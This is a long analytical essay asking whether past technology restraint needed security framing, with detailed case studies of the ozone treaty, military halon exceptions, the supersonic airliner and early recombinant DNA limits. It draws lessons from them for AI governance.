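# Did past technology restraint depend on security framing? Ozone, test bans, weapons bans and the case of AI

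## What is a security framing, and what would show that it was needed?

In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, industrial chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. The public case for the treaty was largely about skin cancer and the environment. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The case for that treaty was also partly about health, because people feared radioactive fallout, but it restricted testing of the most powerful weapons in existence, and the governments that signed it were in an arms race.

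Both treaties are cases of restraint, meaning a binding or observed limit on developing, making, testing or using a technology that an actor could otherwise pursue. How far did such restraint depend on people presenting the technology as a security threat? The answer matters for artificial intelligence because some people who fear an AI catastrophe think democracies will restrain AI only once they see it as a security threat, while others expect security language to speed up its development.

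A framing presents a problem as one of a certain kind, such as health, environment or security, which suggests who should act and how. Environment ministries and regulators handle a chemical presented as a pollutant, but if it is presented as a threat to national survival, defence ministries and heads of government take charge and people expect faster and harsher measures.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

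The usual starting point is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, central figures in the Copenhagen School of international relations. The book describes securitization, the process by which an audience comes to accept that something threatens survival, which takes the issue out of ordinary political bargaining and makes emergency measures legitimate. Allan (2017), in *Second Only to Nuclear War*, applies the book to climate change and lays out the parts of the process. Someone with the authority to be heard, such as a minister, a general or a scientist, makes a "securitizing move". The speaker points to a referent object, the thing in need of protection, which may be a state, an identity group or an ecosystem. The speaker then tells a story in which that object's existence is threatened, there is a point of no return, and there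 is a possible way out.

The difference between making a securitizing move and having it accepted is important. Buzan and his co-authors treat the move as a speech act, meaning that saying the words performs an action. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares this to placing a bet or naming a ship. But in a later definition that Stritzel (2007) quotes, securitization is complete only when a political community shares the understanding that the threat is existential, which is a separate matter from whether the danger is real.

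The audience is the least settled part of the theory. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* discusses other scholars' complaint that researchers can hardly show one explanation is better than another unless someone specifies who the audience is. The complaint applies with some force to treaties, because the people who had to accept a test ban included voters, senators, generals and the government on the other side, and an argument that persuaded one group may have had no effect on another.

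The Copenhagen School also did not recommend securitization as a general remedy. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the worry that talk of security puts the state at the centre and invites escalating responses outside legal and political constraints. Its example is the security dilemma, in which one state arms for defence, others cannot tell that its purpose is defensive and arm too, and all of them end up less safe. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, lists domestic harms that critics associate with securitization, including secrecy, wider executive power and the suspension of individual rights.

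### Words, institutions and emergency measures

Allan's own case shows why "securitized" is too blunt a word for comparing treaties, because a security framing can have a political effect without producing emergency measures. In 1988 a conference in Toronto described the consequences of climate change as "second only to a global nuclear war". The conference helped bring about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science, and the United Nations climate convention. Strong international action did not follow, nor did anything resembling an emergency measure.

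A case can have security language, handling by defence institutions or emergency measures without having the other two. United States patent law lets the government keep an invention secret at the request of a defence agency, without anyone having to persuade the public that survival is at stake. Health law lets many governments quarantine people and shut businesses, and officials can use those powers without mentioning security. Whether the security argument was needed depends on the language used and on its acceptance by people whose agreement mattered. Military involvement is weak evidence that a security argument persuaded anyone.

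This still does not clearly separate security framings from health and environmental ones, since a health warning can also be about mass death. Corry, in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, addresses the claim that risk has become the new security and asks how the politics of risk differs from the politics of threat. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) write that a threat implies a direct causal chain leading to harm, whereas a risk concerns the conditions that make some future harm possible. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* finds both kinds of language in twenty-five statements about AI by government agencies, technical organisations and the media. Threat language identifies concrete adversaries and legitimises extraordinary measures, while risk language goes with prevention through ordinary regulation. By that standard, a warning that a chemical will raise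 cancer rates over decades is not a security framing, however large the increase, though some cases will stay ambiguous under any rule.

The distinction matters for early action, which is restraint adopted while the harm is still uncertain or mostly in the future. Allan reports that Buzan and his co-authors thought most environmental problems stay in normal politics because their dangers lie in a remote and unspecified future. If they are right, a security framing is hardest to establish when early action would need it.

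### Whose survival?

A security argument also has to identify who is in danger. In a national security framing, the state needs protection, usually from a rival, while in a humanity security framing, the human species needs protection, usually from the technology itself. In 1950, an American who adopted the first framing might have feared Soviet nuclear weapons, and one who adopted the second might have feared nuclear weapons in general. Scholars use the term macrosecuritization when an audience accepts that there is a threat to something larger than a state, in this case humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, give two reasons why the Copenhagen School had expected most securitization to happen at the level of states and similar groups: such groups easily cast each other as threats, and it is hard to find an audience for a claim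 made on behalf of the whole world.

The political scientist Nathan Sears built a theory on that difficulty. In *Existential Security* (2020), he argued that existing security policy is poorly suited to human-made dangers that could end civilisation, and that a national security framing could make them worse. He proposed "existential security", in which humankind is the thing to be protected. His doctoral dissertation then asked why states so often fail to act on these dangers, a pattern he called macrosecuritization failure.

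Sears's dissertation argues that because no world authority can declare an emergency for humanity, the great powers decide together whether one exists. In this account, a humanity framing competes with a national one inside each power. The powers have room to agree on extraordinary action when the humanity framing prevails, but when the national framing does, each fears its rival more than the shared danger and puts its own strength first. Three variables influence which framing prevails: how stable the distribution of power among states is, the power and interests of the domestic actors who make security arguments to state audiences, and what political leaders believe about the threats. Sears applied this scheme to the control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the ban on biological weapons and AI.

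The scheme is useful but nearly circular. Agreement among the great powers that a danger demands extraordinary action is almost the same thing as the success it is supposed to explain, so most of the explanation has to come from the three variables. Rivalry alone cannot provide it, since the superpowers reached several agreements at the height of the Cold War. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, calls the control of anti-ballistic missiles an excellent example of great-power cooperation. The two framings are also often intertwined, as Lewis-Jones (2025) notes in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, because a state does not survive the collapse of civilisation. A leader may sign a treaty for both reasons, which makes it hard for historians to tell which framing mattered more.

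Other writers rely less on competing framings to explain the same failures. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, compare nuclear weapons with climate change and find that policy makers in a world of states tend to "eternalize" global threats. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but puts more weight on timing. Its author's summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people disagree about how dangerous a technology is while it is new, and by the time they agree, the social arrangements that have grown up around it make it hard to remove. On this account, a humanity framing can fail even without a competing national framing, because it persuades people too late.

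Hobson and Corry raise a different objection, to what could happen if a humanity framing succeeds. They argue that people have long used the word "humanity" to exclude others, even though it sounds inclusive, and that treating the species as one endangered population hides how unequally people produce and suffer extreme risks. Adding distant risks to direct threats further widens what can count as a security problem, since there is always some condition that might one day lead to disaster. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which in their reading leads to pervasive planetary surveillance. They also doubt that national security's habits of dividing people into us and them and appealing to necessity disappear when the aim is to protect the planet. Somebody still has to decide what humanity needs, so a dominant set of interests could be presented as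 humanity's and enforced by a global security elite.

Sears had seen part of this. In reflections from 2020 that Belfield quotes, he called his own work "guilty of papering-over difference". The objection has no bearing on whether security arguments were necessary for past restraint. But it adds a drawback to relying on them, which makes it more important to know whether an approach with fewer drawbacks would have worked.

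### Three claims about necessity

People who say that restraint "needs" a security argument may mean quite different things.

The strict claim is that no catastrophic technology is ever restrained without a security framing. One counterexample would refute it, provided that the technology could have caused a catastrophe, the limit was binding or observed, and nobody whose agreement was required agreed because of a security framing. A defender could reject any counterexample by counting every warning of grave harm as a security framing, but then the claim would be true by definition and wouldn't help anyone decide how to argue for a treaty.

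According to the strategic-technology claim, a security framing is needed only where states see the technology as a source of power. The ozone treaty could refute this only if governments valued refrigerants and aerosol propellants for their strategic uses. A counterexample would be a technology that states saw as a source of power but gave up for reasons other than security, such as health, cost or moral disgust. Such cases are hard to recognise because defence ministries talk about security whenever anyone proposes to limit a weapon. Every archive will therefore contain some security argument, and its presence proves little. Better evidence would show whether a decision-maker changed position after hearing the argument or had already decided on other grounds.

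The stage claim is narrower than this and holds that a security argument is needed only at one stage, such as winning over a legislature or a defence ministry. A campaign could fit the claim by talking about children's health for years and turning to security when the treaty reaches the senators. To be testable, the claim has to name the stage in advance, and it applies only where that legislature or ministry has a role in the decision. A treaty that passed the named stage without a security argument would refute the claim, as would evidence that the argument was just as necessary at other stages.

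A case where a security framing took hold but no restraint followed, such as climate change after Toronto, refutes none of the three. It shows that the framing was not sufficient, but the framing might still have been necessary. Nor does a treaty that followed a security argument show that the argument was needed, since the treaty may have had other causes. The political science blog Duck of Minerva makes a related criticism of the whole approach, that securitization describes a process and falls well short of a full causal theory. To show necessity, historians would have to establish what the same government would have done if nobody had made the security argument. They can do this only indirectly, through the timing of decisions, records of private deliberation and comparisons between similar cases.

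### Why weapons and pollutants make a poor comparison

A simple comparison of arms treaties, which are full of security talk, with environmental treaties, which have much less of it, cannot separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the object being restricted. If restraint needed different arguments in the two groups, either could be the reason. A state that gives up a weapon worries that a rival will keep it, so it wants verification, and its armed forces have a say. With a pollutant, the worries are costs to industry and whether a substitute exists. These differences would exist under any framing, and they also influence which framing people choose.

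The remedy is to look for cases where the two come apart, as in this table.

| | Security framing accepted | No security framing accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapon** | Restraint fits all three claims and cannot decide between them. Candidates: the bans on biological and chemical weapons. | Restraint counts against all three claims. Candidate: the 1963 test ban, if the health argument carried it. |
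| **Not a weapon** | Restraint suggests that the framing can help outside the military field; failure shows that it is not sufficient. Candidate: climate change. | Restraint refutes the strict claim if the danger was catastrophic, and leaves the strategic-technology claim standing. Candidate: the ozone layer. |

The placements are provisional, and the test ban could end up on either side. The rows also only approximate what the strategic-technology claim is about. Some weapons have little military value and are therefore easy to give up, while governments see some technologies that are not weapons, most clearly AI, as sources of power.

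The rows and columns also don't show whom a limit binds. A state can place limits on its own developers (self-restraint) or try to impose them on others (restraint of rivals). A national security framing readily supports restraint of rivals, for instance through export controls, and may weaken the case for self-restraint.

### The four stages

A framing can matter at some points in the life of a treaty and not at others, because the audience changes.

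At the agenda stage, somebody has to get governments to treat the problem as theirs. Allan's study is evidence about this stage alone. The central scientific estimate, that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, was available in 1979 and had not changed by 1988, and the Toronto conference presented no authoritative new evidence. In Allan's reading, scientists had changed how they described the problem. They had begun to stress that the consequences were uncertain and possibly catastrophic, in terms they had developed in earlier debates over nuclear winter and the ozone hole. This supports the view that a security framing can put an issue on the agenda, though Allan grants that the growing scientific consensus and the conference's specific policy proposals also contributed.

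Negotiation involves other governments, as well as the ministries and industries that the terms will affect. At this stage, a security argument can be a reason to settle or a reason to refuse inspection. A legislature then decides whether to ratify the agreement. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so a minority who distrust the other side can block one that most of the public wants. An argument that has little effect on voters may therefore still decide the outcome.

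Compliance is the longest stage, and its audience is the laboratories, armed forces and firms that must stop the restricted work, some of which are hidden. Belfield asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, given that the Soviet Union signed it and then launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. The treaty can be entered in the table as restraint if the history ends at ratification, but if it also covers compliance, the Soviet Union needs a separate entry.

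## Was the ozone layer protected without a security argument?

The ozone layer is the most promising counterexample to the strict claim. Governments put binding limits on a profitable family of chemicals, apparently without anyone having to describe them as a security threat. Whether this is a real counterexample depends on which arguments people used between 1974 and 1988, and on who changed position after hearing them.

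### How a refrigerant causes skin cancer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced refrigerants that were toxic or flammable. They hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen and also lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 30 miles up. There, strong ultraviolet light splits the molecule and frees a chlorine atom, which takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and then loses it again to a stray oxygen atom:

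Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which damages skin cells and the lens of the eye, so a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer and cataracts. Halons, a related family of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, release bromine, which destroys ozone in a similar way.

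### Spray cans, 1974 to 1978

The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina set out the chlorine theory in a 1974 paper. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Sunstein, points out that other researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer three years earlier and estimated that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases a year. The theory therefore had obvious implications for health from the start. Industry attacked the chemistry, and a senior executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was purely speculative.

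American consumers still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Sunstein attributes this to the fact that skin cancer and the loss of a "protective shield" around the earth are easy to picture, and that giving up spray cans is not much of a hardship.

Congress followed in 1977 with an amendment to the Clean Air Act. It let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger public health or welfare. In 1978 the EPA used a different law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, to ban CFC propellants in all but essential aerosols, and production of aerosols using them fell by nearly 95%. The ban came seven years before anyone published measurements of the Antarctic ozone loss. The lawmakers argued for the amendment on health grounds and set a low standard of proof within ordinary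 regulatory law.

### A warning of collapse, 1983 to 1985

The health argument had little effect in Europe. The public there was fairly indifferent, CFC exports earned Britain a good deal of foreign exchange, and the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers. The United States also lost interest for a while. In 1982, under President Reagan, members of the American delegation indicated that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. In 1983, after a new administrator took over the EPA, the United States began asking other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which required little of Americans because the ban was already in place at home.

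In January 1985 the American negotiators tried a more frightening argument. According to *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019), they presented a new theory from Harvard University that the ozone layer would collapse if chlorine in the atmosphere passed a certain threshold. Of everything historians report from the negotiations, this argument comes closest to a securitizing move, and it included a point of no return. The European Community's negotiators, the audience whose agreement the Americans needed, rejected it as alarmist, and the talks stayed deadlocked.

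Governments could agree only on something much weaker that year. Forty-three countries met in Vienna in March 1985, and twenty signed a framework convention that obliged them to take appropriate measures and to gather and share data, but named no chemical. Supporters argued for it as a precaution, while the objections in Washington were about regulation. Allen Wallis, a senior State Department official, advised Secretary of State George Shultz to withhold authority to sign, arguing that the convention would lead to international rules and undo the administration's deregulation at home. Pressure from business representatives helped overcome his opposition. The Americans also won a resolution at Vienna to restart talks on a binding protocol, with 1987 as the target.

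In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984. Sunstein argues that the "hole", which grew to the size of the United States, played a significant part in transforming the politics. Militello thinks people have overestimated its importance and that its effect on the negotiations was negligible. He credits the steady work of American scientists and a large international assessment in 1986 by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, which concluded that continued growth in CFC emissions would cause large ozone losses. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the hole may have moved the public while negotiators relied on the assessment. A NASA panel did not authoritatively establish that CFCs were the main cause of the hole until 1988, after governments had signed the protocol.

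### Washington and Montreal, 1986 to 1988

From the summer of 1986, the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet body chaired by Attorney General Edwin Meese, worked out the American position, because carrying out a treaty would require domestic regulations. The Secretary of Defense was a member, and National Security Council officials joined its meetings on ozone, so defence officials could have made a security argument for or against a treaty. Militello's account of the quarrel that followed includes no such argument. The EPA and the State Department wanted deep cuts. Militello lists the critics as officials from the Interior, Commerce and Agriculture departments, the White House science office and the White House staff. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel wanted to wait for a scientific consensus, doubted that substitutes were safe and affordable, and thought all countries should join and bear the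 same burden. The Office of Management and Budget was also sceptical.

The Senate supported strict limits on ozone-depleting chemicals before there was a treaty to ratify. In 1987 it voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging President Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, an automatic cut of at least half and the chemicals' virtual elimination.

Of the influences inside the administration, Sunstein gives most weight to a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers, which found that the value of preventing future skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, even on industry's estimate. He quotes a high-level participant who called the study a major break in the dispute. According to Militello, Shultz took the case to Reagan, and his department argued that backing out would damage American credibility and that a treaty would be a success for foreign environmental policy. It also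 argued that without a treaty the EPA would have to regulate only American firms, and that both parties in Congress wanted the agreement. A presidential election was also coming. American producers, who by then expected to sell substitutes, supported international controls too.

More than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had proposed cuts of about 95%, while the European Community preferred a freeze. They agreed to cut CFCs by half by 1998 and to freeze three halons from 1992. The governments that wanted strict controls stressed irreversibility, arguing that because some CFCs last a century or more, delay would mean costlier measures later. India and China replied that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of its CFCs, and developing countries obtained a ten-year grace period. A fund to help them pay also became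 part of the arrangement. Trade restrictions against countries outside the treaty gave those countries a reason to join.

The Senate approved the protocol unanimously on 14 March 1988. In his statement on signing the ratification, Reagan spoke of the future quality of the global environment and "the health and well-being of all peoples of the world". He did not mention national security or the survival of the species.

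### What the United States expected to gain

The EPA's figures for the United States, which Sunstein reproduces, compare three cases. The money is in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
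| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefits come from a projection that runs to the year 2165. Without controls, the EPA expected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by then and more than twenty-five million cases of cataract. With a 50% cut in CFCs, it expected 200,000 deaths and two million cataracts. The analysts put a money value on the difference and used a fairly low discount rate, which is the percentage by which a benefit's value falls for each year it is delayed. Over such a long period, the result depends heavily on that rate. At 2% a year, a dollar of benefit a century away is worth 14 cents today, and at 5% it is worth less than one cent.

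Sunstein grants that the numbers are open to question and that the EPA may have had an interest in a favourable result. His own estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, is far more modest. In it, the protocol prevents about 333,500 skin cancer deaths worldwide by 2060, a fraction of what the EPA expected in the United States over a longer period. Even so, the benefits in that estimate are nearly five times the costs. The EPA's figures could contain very large errors and the benefits would still exceed the costs, since it put the benefits of the United States acting alone at about sixty-five times the costs.

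That last ratio is the basis of Sunstein's main argument. Many international problems are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each country does best by carrying on regardless of what the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. He argues that ozone was different because the United States would gain by cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, so it had no reason to cheat. In the table, unilateral action still leaves the ozone layer almost as depleted by 2100 as doing nothing, because other countries' emissions grow. Most of the gain from acting alone comes from delaying the depletion, and the treaty is worth more than twice as much.

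Sunstein uses the same reasoning to explain why the United States rejected the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Prominent analyses suggested that Kyoto's costs to Americans would far exceed its benefits to them, and China had no obligation to cut its emissions. On this account, a government's expected gains and losses explain both outcomes, with little role for how the problem was framed.

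Magraw, an American official for most of the period from 1992 to 2001, disputes this from experience in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*. He says that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis did much to set policy on Kyoto. In his account, agencies argued from their own mandates and values, and the obstacles were a Congress hostile to regulation, an administration close to the oil industry and bitter partisanship. When one of his staff asked President George W. Bush in 2001 why he would not sign, people present remembered him answering that it "wouldn't be cool". Magraw also thinks cost-benefit analysis fails for climate change, because the uncertainties are vast and analysts cannot put a price on many of the losses or on fairness between countries and generations.

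Nearly all of this criticism concerns Kyoto. Magraw does not challenge the Montreal figures, and he says that the scientific uncertainty about ozone was small by comparison. His account of how agencies behave fits 1987, when the EPA and the budget office took the expected sides. But a participant said that the economists' study helped end the dispute over Montreal. This is evidence that the argument changed the decision, though it is only one participant's judgment, and Shultz's intervention and the coming election may have mattered as much. None of these explanations includes a security argument.

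### Was it a security framing after all?

Two scholars have nevertheless linked the ozone treaty to security, in different senses. Nathan Sears, whose theory contrasts humanity framings of security with national ones, counted the ozone hole as a partial success for the humanity framing, according to summaries of his work. Militello links the treaty to national security, writing that "U.S. economic primacy and U.S. security" were at stake for American business and the American government.

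Militello's claim has little support. His economic evidence is good, showing that American firms already faced strict rules and wanted their competitors to face them too. For security, he relies on a general interpretation of American foreign policy since 1945, in which spreading domestic regulation abroad makes the United States safer. That may describe a deep motive, but he does not show an official making the argument or anyone accepting it. The closest he comes is the State Department's concern for American credibility, which governments raise about almost any negotiation. He also notes that Cold War competition encouraged American atmospheric research, which helps explain why the scientists were ready but is not evidence that anyone presented CFCs as a threat to the state.

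The humanity reading is harder to dismiss, partly because some of the fears went well beyond cancer. Militello reports that some historians attribute the speed of the political response to fears that extra ultraviolet light would wipe out phytoplankton and harm photosynthesis in green plants, threatening food supplies everywhere. Sunstein cites a judgment that the risk of catastrophic global damage helped make regulation worthwhile even without exact figures. Governments also acted together on behalf of people everywhere.

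The ozone case still does not meet the Copenhagen School's narrow definition of securitization, which requires an accepted threat to survival and emergency measures. The one clear attempt to argue that the ozone layer could suddenly collapse did not persuade the Europeans. The argument that prevailed in Washington concerned cancer deaths and their cost, and the measures were production schedules with grace periods, which legislatures approved in the usual way. Hobson and Corry's distinction also suggests that this was not a security case, because nobody intended CFCs to cause harm and they raised the odds of it over many decades.

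The strict claim therefore fails if ozone depletion was a potential catastrophe. Losing half the ozone layer by 2100 would seem to qualify. If the word is reserved for human extinction or the end of civilisation, the case for calling ozone depletion a potential catastrophe has to rest on the fears about plants and plankton. The evidence about what persuaded people is also mostly American. Britain's later change of position had much to do with the commercial prospects of substitutes, but it is much less clear what persuaded the Soviet Union and Japan, which had resisted deep cuts, so it is only an inference that security framing didn't sway either of them.

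A broad definition of security framing includes any appeal to protect humanity from a grave common danger. Under this definition, Sears's classification makes sense and the ozone case supports the strict claim. But a skin cancer campaign also counts as a security framing, as do most public health campaigns with ambitious goals, and the strict claim becomes true by definition. The ozone case lacks a national security framing under either definition.

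The Senate vote also refutes the stage claim, if that claim means that a treaty needs a security argument to win ratification. Senators had endorsed stronger terms than the final ones before the Montreal treaty existed, and then approved it without dissent. Support from the security establishment is not enough to win ratification either. Magraw points out that by 2008 the Senate had still not approved the United Nations convention on the law of the sea, although the security establishment, industry, environmental groups and Presidents Clinton and Bush all favoured it. The Montreal vote does not refute a version of the stage claim limited to weapons, because no senator had reason to fear that the Soviet Union would gain a military advantage by secretly making refrigerants.

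### Halons and the armed forces

CFCs and halons had military uses, and people used security arguments to justify exceptions for them. The Department of Defense bought more than 28 million pounds of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1989 and 1990. It used them to cool ships, missiles and submarines, to clean electronics, and above all to put out fires in aircraft and armoured vehicles, where an extinguisher has to stop an explosion without killing the crew.

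The treaty allowed this without an explicit military exemption. It limits production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Neither the treaty nor the American law that implemented it restricted use, so a government could stockpile the chemicals before production ended and keep using them afterwards. The Pentagon planned to do this for "mission critical" needs. GAO's *Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1991), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the department had defined those needs so broadly that each service could largely decide for itself. The definition covered anything that directly affected combat capability and anything that affected the operability of combat equipment. The Army applied it to only one use of halon, suppressing explosions in the crew and turret areas of certain combat vehicles, while the Navy applied it to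 all halon use on ships, in aircraft and on flight lines. The Navy estimated that it might need up to twenty years to give up some of the chemicals.

The two services faced the same treaty and the same kinds of fire but had reached very different views of what national defence required. Some of the difference may be technical, since fire is especially dangerous at sea. But the auditors also found the Navy replacing carbon dioxide extinguishers with halon ones on more than 200 existing warships, which is hard to call unavoidable. More than 9,000 military specifications still required contractors to use ozone-depleting chemicals, and by September 1991 the department had revised one standard to allow alternatives.

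Congress then used the defence authorisation law for 1993 to create a reserve of ozone-depleting chemicals for mission-critical needs, and to bar new defence contracts from requiring the most damaging ones unless a senior procurement official approved. The U.S. Army's *Army Ozone Depleting Substances (ODS) Elimination Program* (2020) reports that the Army had cut its use of these chemicals in weapon systems by 99% from the 1994 level. It had stopped using CFC refrigerants in older weapon systems and had fitted halon-free fire suppression in the engine compartments of several vehicles, including the Abrams tank. Its remaining stock was 1.3 million pounds of one halon, enough to support tanks and helicopters through 2050.

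The programme's stated purpose is to protect the Army's readiness by ending its dependence on the chemicals. Once production was due to stop, weapons that needed halon had a supply problem, so the concern for readiness that had justified the reserve also became a reason to find substitutes. The ozone case gives modest support to the strategic-technology claim. Concerns about health and cost were enough to limit most CFCs, which had no military importance. Where the chemicals contributed to military power, the limits came later and left exceptions, though the armed forces eventually cut back under pressure from a law and a shrinking supply.

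### The ozone layer today

Governments have tightened the protocol several times, beginning in London in 1990 with an agreement to end CFC production by 2000. By November 2026, when the parties met in Kigali, they had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. If policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the 2022 scientific assessment, as summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

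The Antarctic ozone hole varies too much from year to year for any single year to show the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization's ozone bulletin (WMO 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The American atmospheric agency NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. NOAA still expects recovery later this century. A NASA scientist estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

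A more persistent problem comes from a civilian exception. The protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that these emissions are holding recovery back. Together with space debris, they could delay it by up to a decade, into the 2070s, according to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

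## What else have democracies restrained without a security argument?

Democracies have also limited a supersonic airliner, a laboratory technique and the anti-personnel landmine. A sceptic can discount the ozone treaty because no country was racing another to build better refrigerants, scientists had thirteen years to study the danger before governments signed, and CFCs were not weapons, but each objection fails to apply to one of these three cases. How much the governments gave up also matters, because it is easy to restrain a technology that few people wanted.

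### The supersonic airliner, 1971

In the 1960s the United States government agreed to pay most of the cost of developing a supersonic transport (SST), a passenger aircraft that would fly faster than sound. Britain and France were building Concorde, and the Soviet Union was building the Tu-144. Supporters of the American aircraft said the country needed to win this race. According to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, they promised as many as 50,000 jobs and warned that losing would send a fortune in airline dollars overseas. They also treated speed as the measure of a nation's standing in aviation.

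This was an argument from rivalry, and one of the rivals was the Soviet Union. It was not quite a national security framing, because supporters mostly said that prestige and trade were at stake, and seldom the survival of the state. But it resembles the argument people make against restraint in technological races, that others will build the technology anyway, so stopping only gives them the lead.

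Opponents of the supersonic transport (SST) objected to its noise, its effects on the stratosphere and its cost. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for about six months, making up to eight booms a day, and roughly a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had reviewed the SST programme for the White House, warned that one SST would be as loud on takeoff as fifty jumbo jets.

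The ozone argument against the SST was weaker at the time than people later remembered. In March 1971 James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, told a House committee that water vapour from a fleet of SSTs would thin the ozone layer and cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year. Supporters of the aircraft ridiculed him for his interest in UFOs. The chemist Harold Johnston published a more influential calculation about nitrogen oxides in the exhaust that August, months after the decisive votes.

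People across the political spectrum opposed the subsidy because of its cost, including the economists Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, who disagreed about much else.

The Senate first rejected funding for the supersonic transport (SST) in December 1970, and the two houses compromised on funding it until the end of March. The House then refused further money by 215 votes to 204, according to *Senate Defeats SST*, though The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204* gives a different count. On 24 March an amendment to restore the funds failed in the Senate by 46 votes to 51 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*). President Nixon had lobbied for the aircraft himself. He telephoned one wavering Republican senator to plead for support, and the vice president stood ready to break a tie, according to Time's *How the SST Died*. Nixon still lost 17 Republicans, more than a third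 of the party's senators. When supporters tried to revive the project in May, the Senate struck out $85.3 million by 58 votes to 37.

The amendment would have passed if three senators had switched sides in March. With a margin that small, concerns about noise, ozone and cost may each have been decisive, and we cannot separate their effects using the vote counts. The result does show that a legislature can reject an appeal to rivalry, even one backed by a president, in favor of arguments about nuisance, health and public money.

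Congress gave up less than the supporters claimed, and the cancellation probably spared the United States a commercial loss. According to HistoryLink, airlines had ordered 122 of the aircraft, and the cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs. But Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* reports that the countries that kept building supersonic airliners produced only 20 Concordes and 17 Tu-144s, with massive subsidies. Air France and British Airways each took seven production Concordes and paid far less than the list price.

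The limit was also narrow, because Congress withdrew public money but did not forbid anyone to build the aircraft. The day after the vote, NZPA-Reuter reported that American firms were trying to form a consortium in response to a supposed Japanese offer of $1 billion. A firmer restriction followed in 1973, when the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal that ban.

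The SST does not test the strict claim, since nobody established that it could cause a catastrophe. It is only weak evidence against the strategic-technology claim, because an airliner adds little to a country's military strength. It does help answer the objection about races, because legislators heard that the country's rivals would gain if it stopped, and they stopped anyway. However, many of them had come to doubt that the race was worth winning.

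### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1977

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and multiply it inside bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally make a dangerous microbe, for example by putting genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. In July 1974 a group under the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they complied. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, calls the response to the new technology remarkably swift.

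Nobody had fallen ill, and the scientists had no measurements of harm like those that later showed ozone loss over Antarctica, so the pause is a clearer case of early action than the Montreal Protocol.

In February 1975 about 90 American scientists and 60 from twelve other countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and reporters present. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* describes three and a half tense days of highly technical discussion. The participants had little data on the experiments' risks. They decided the technology was too important to restrict and that work should continue under strict guidelines.

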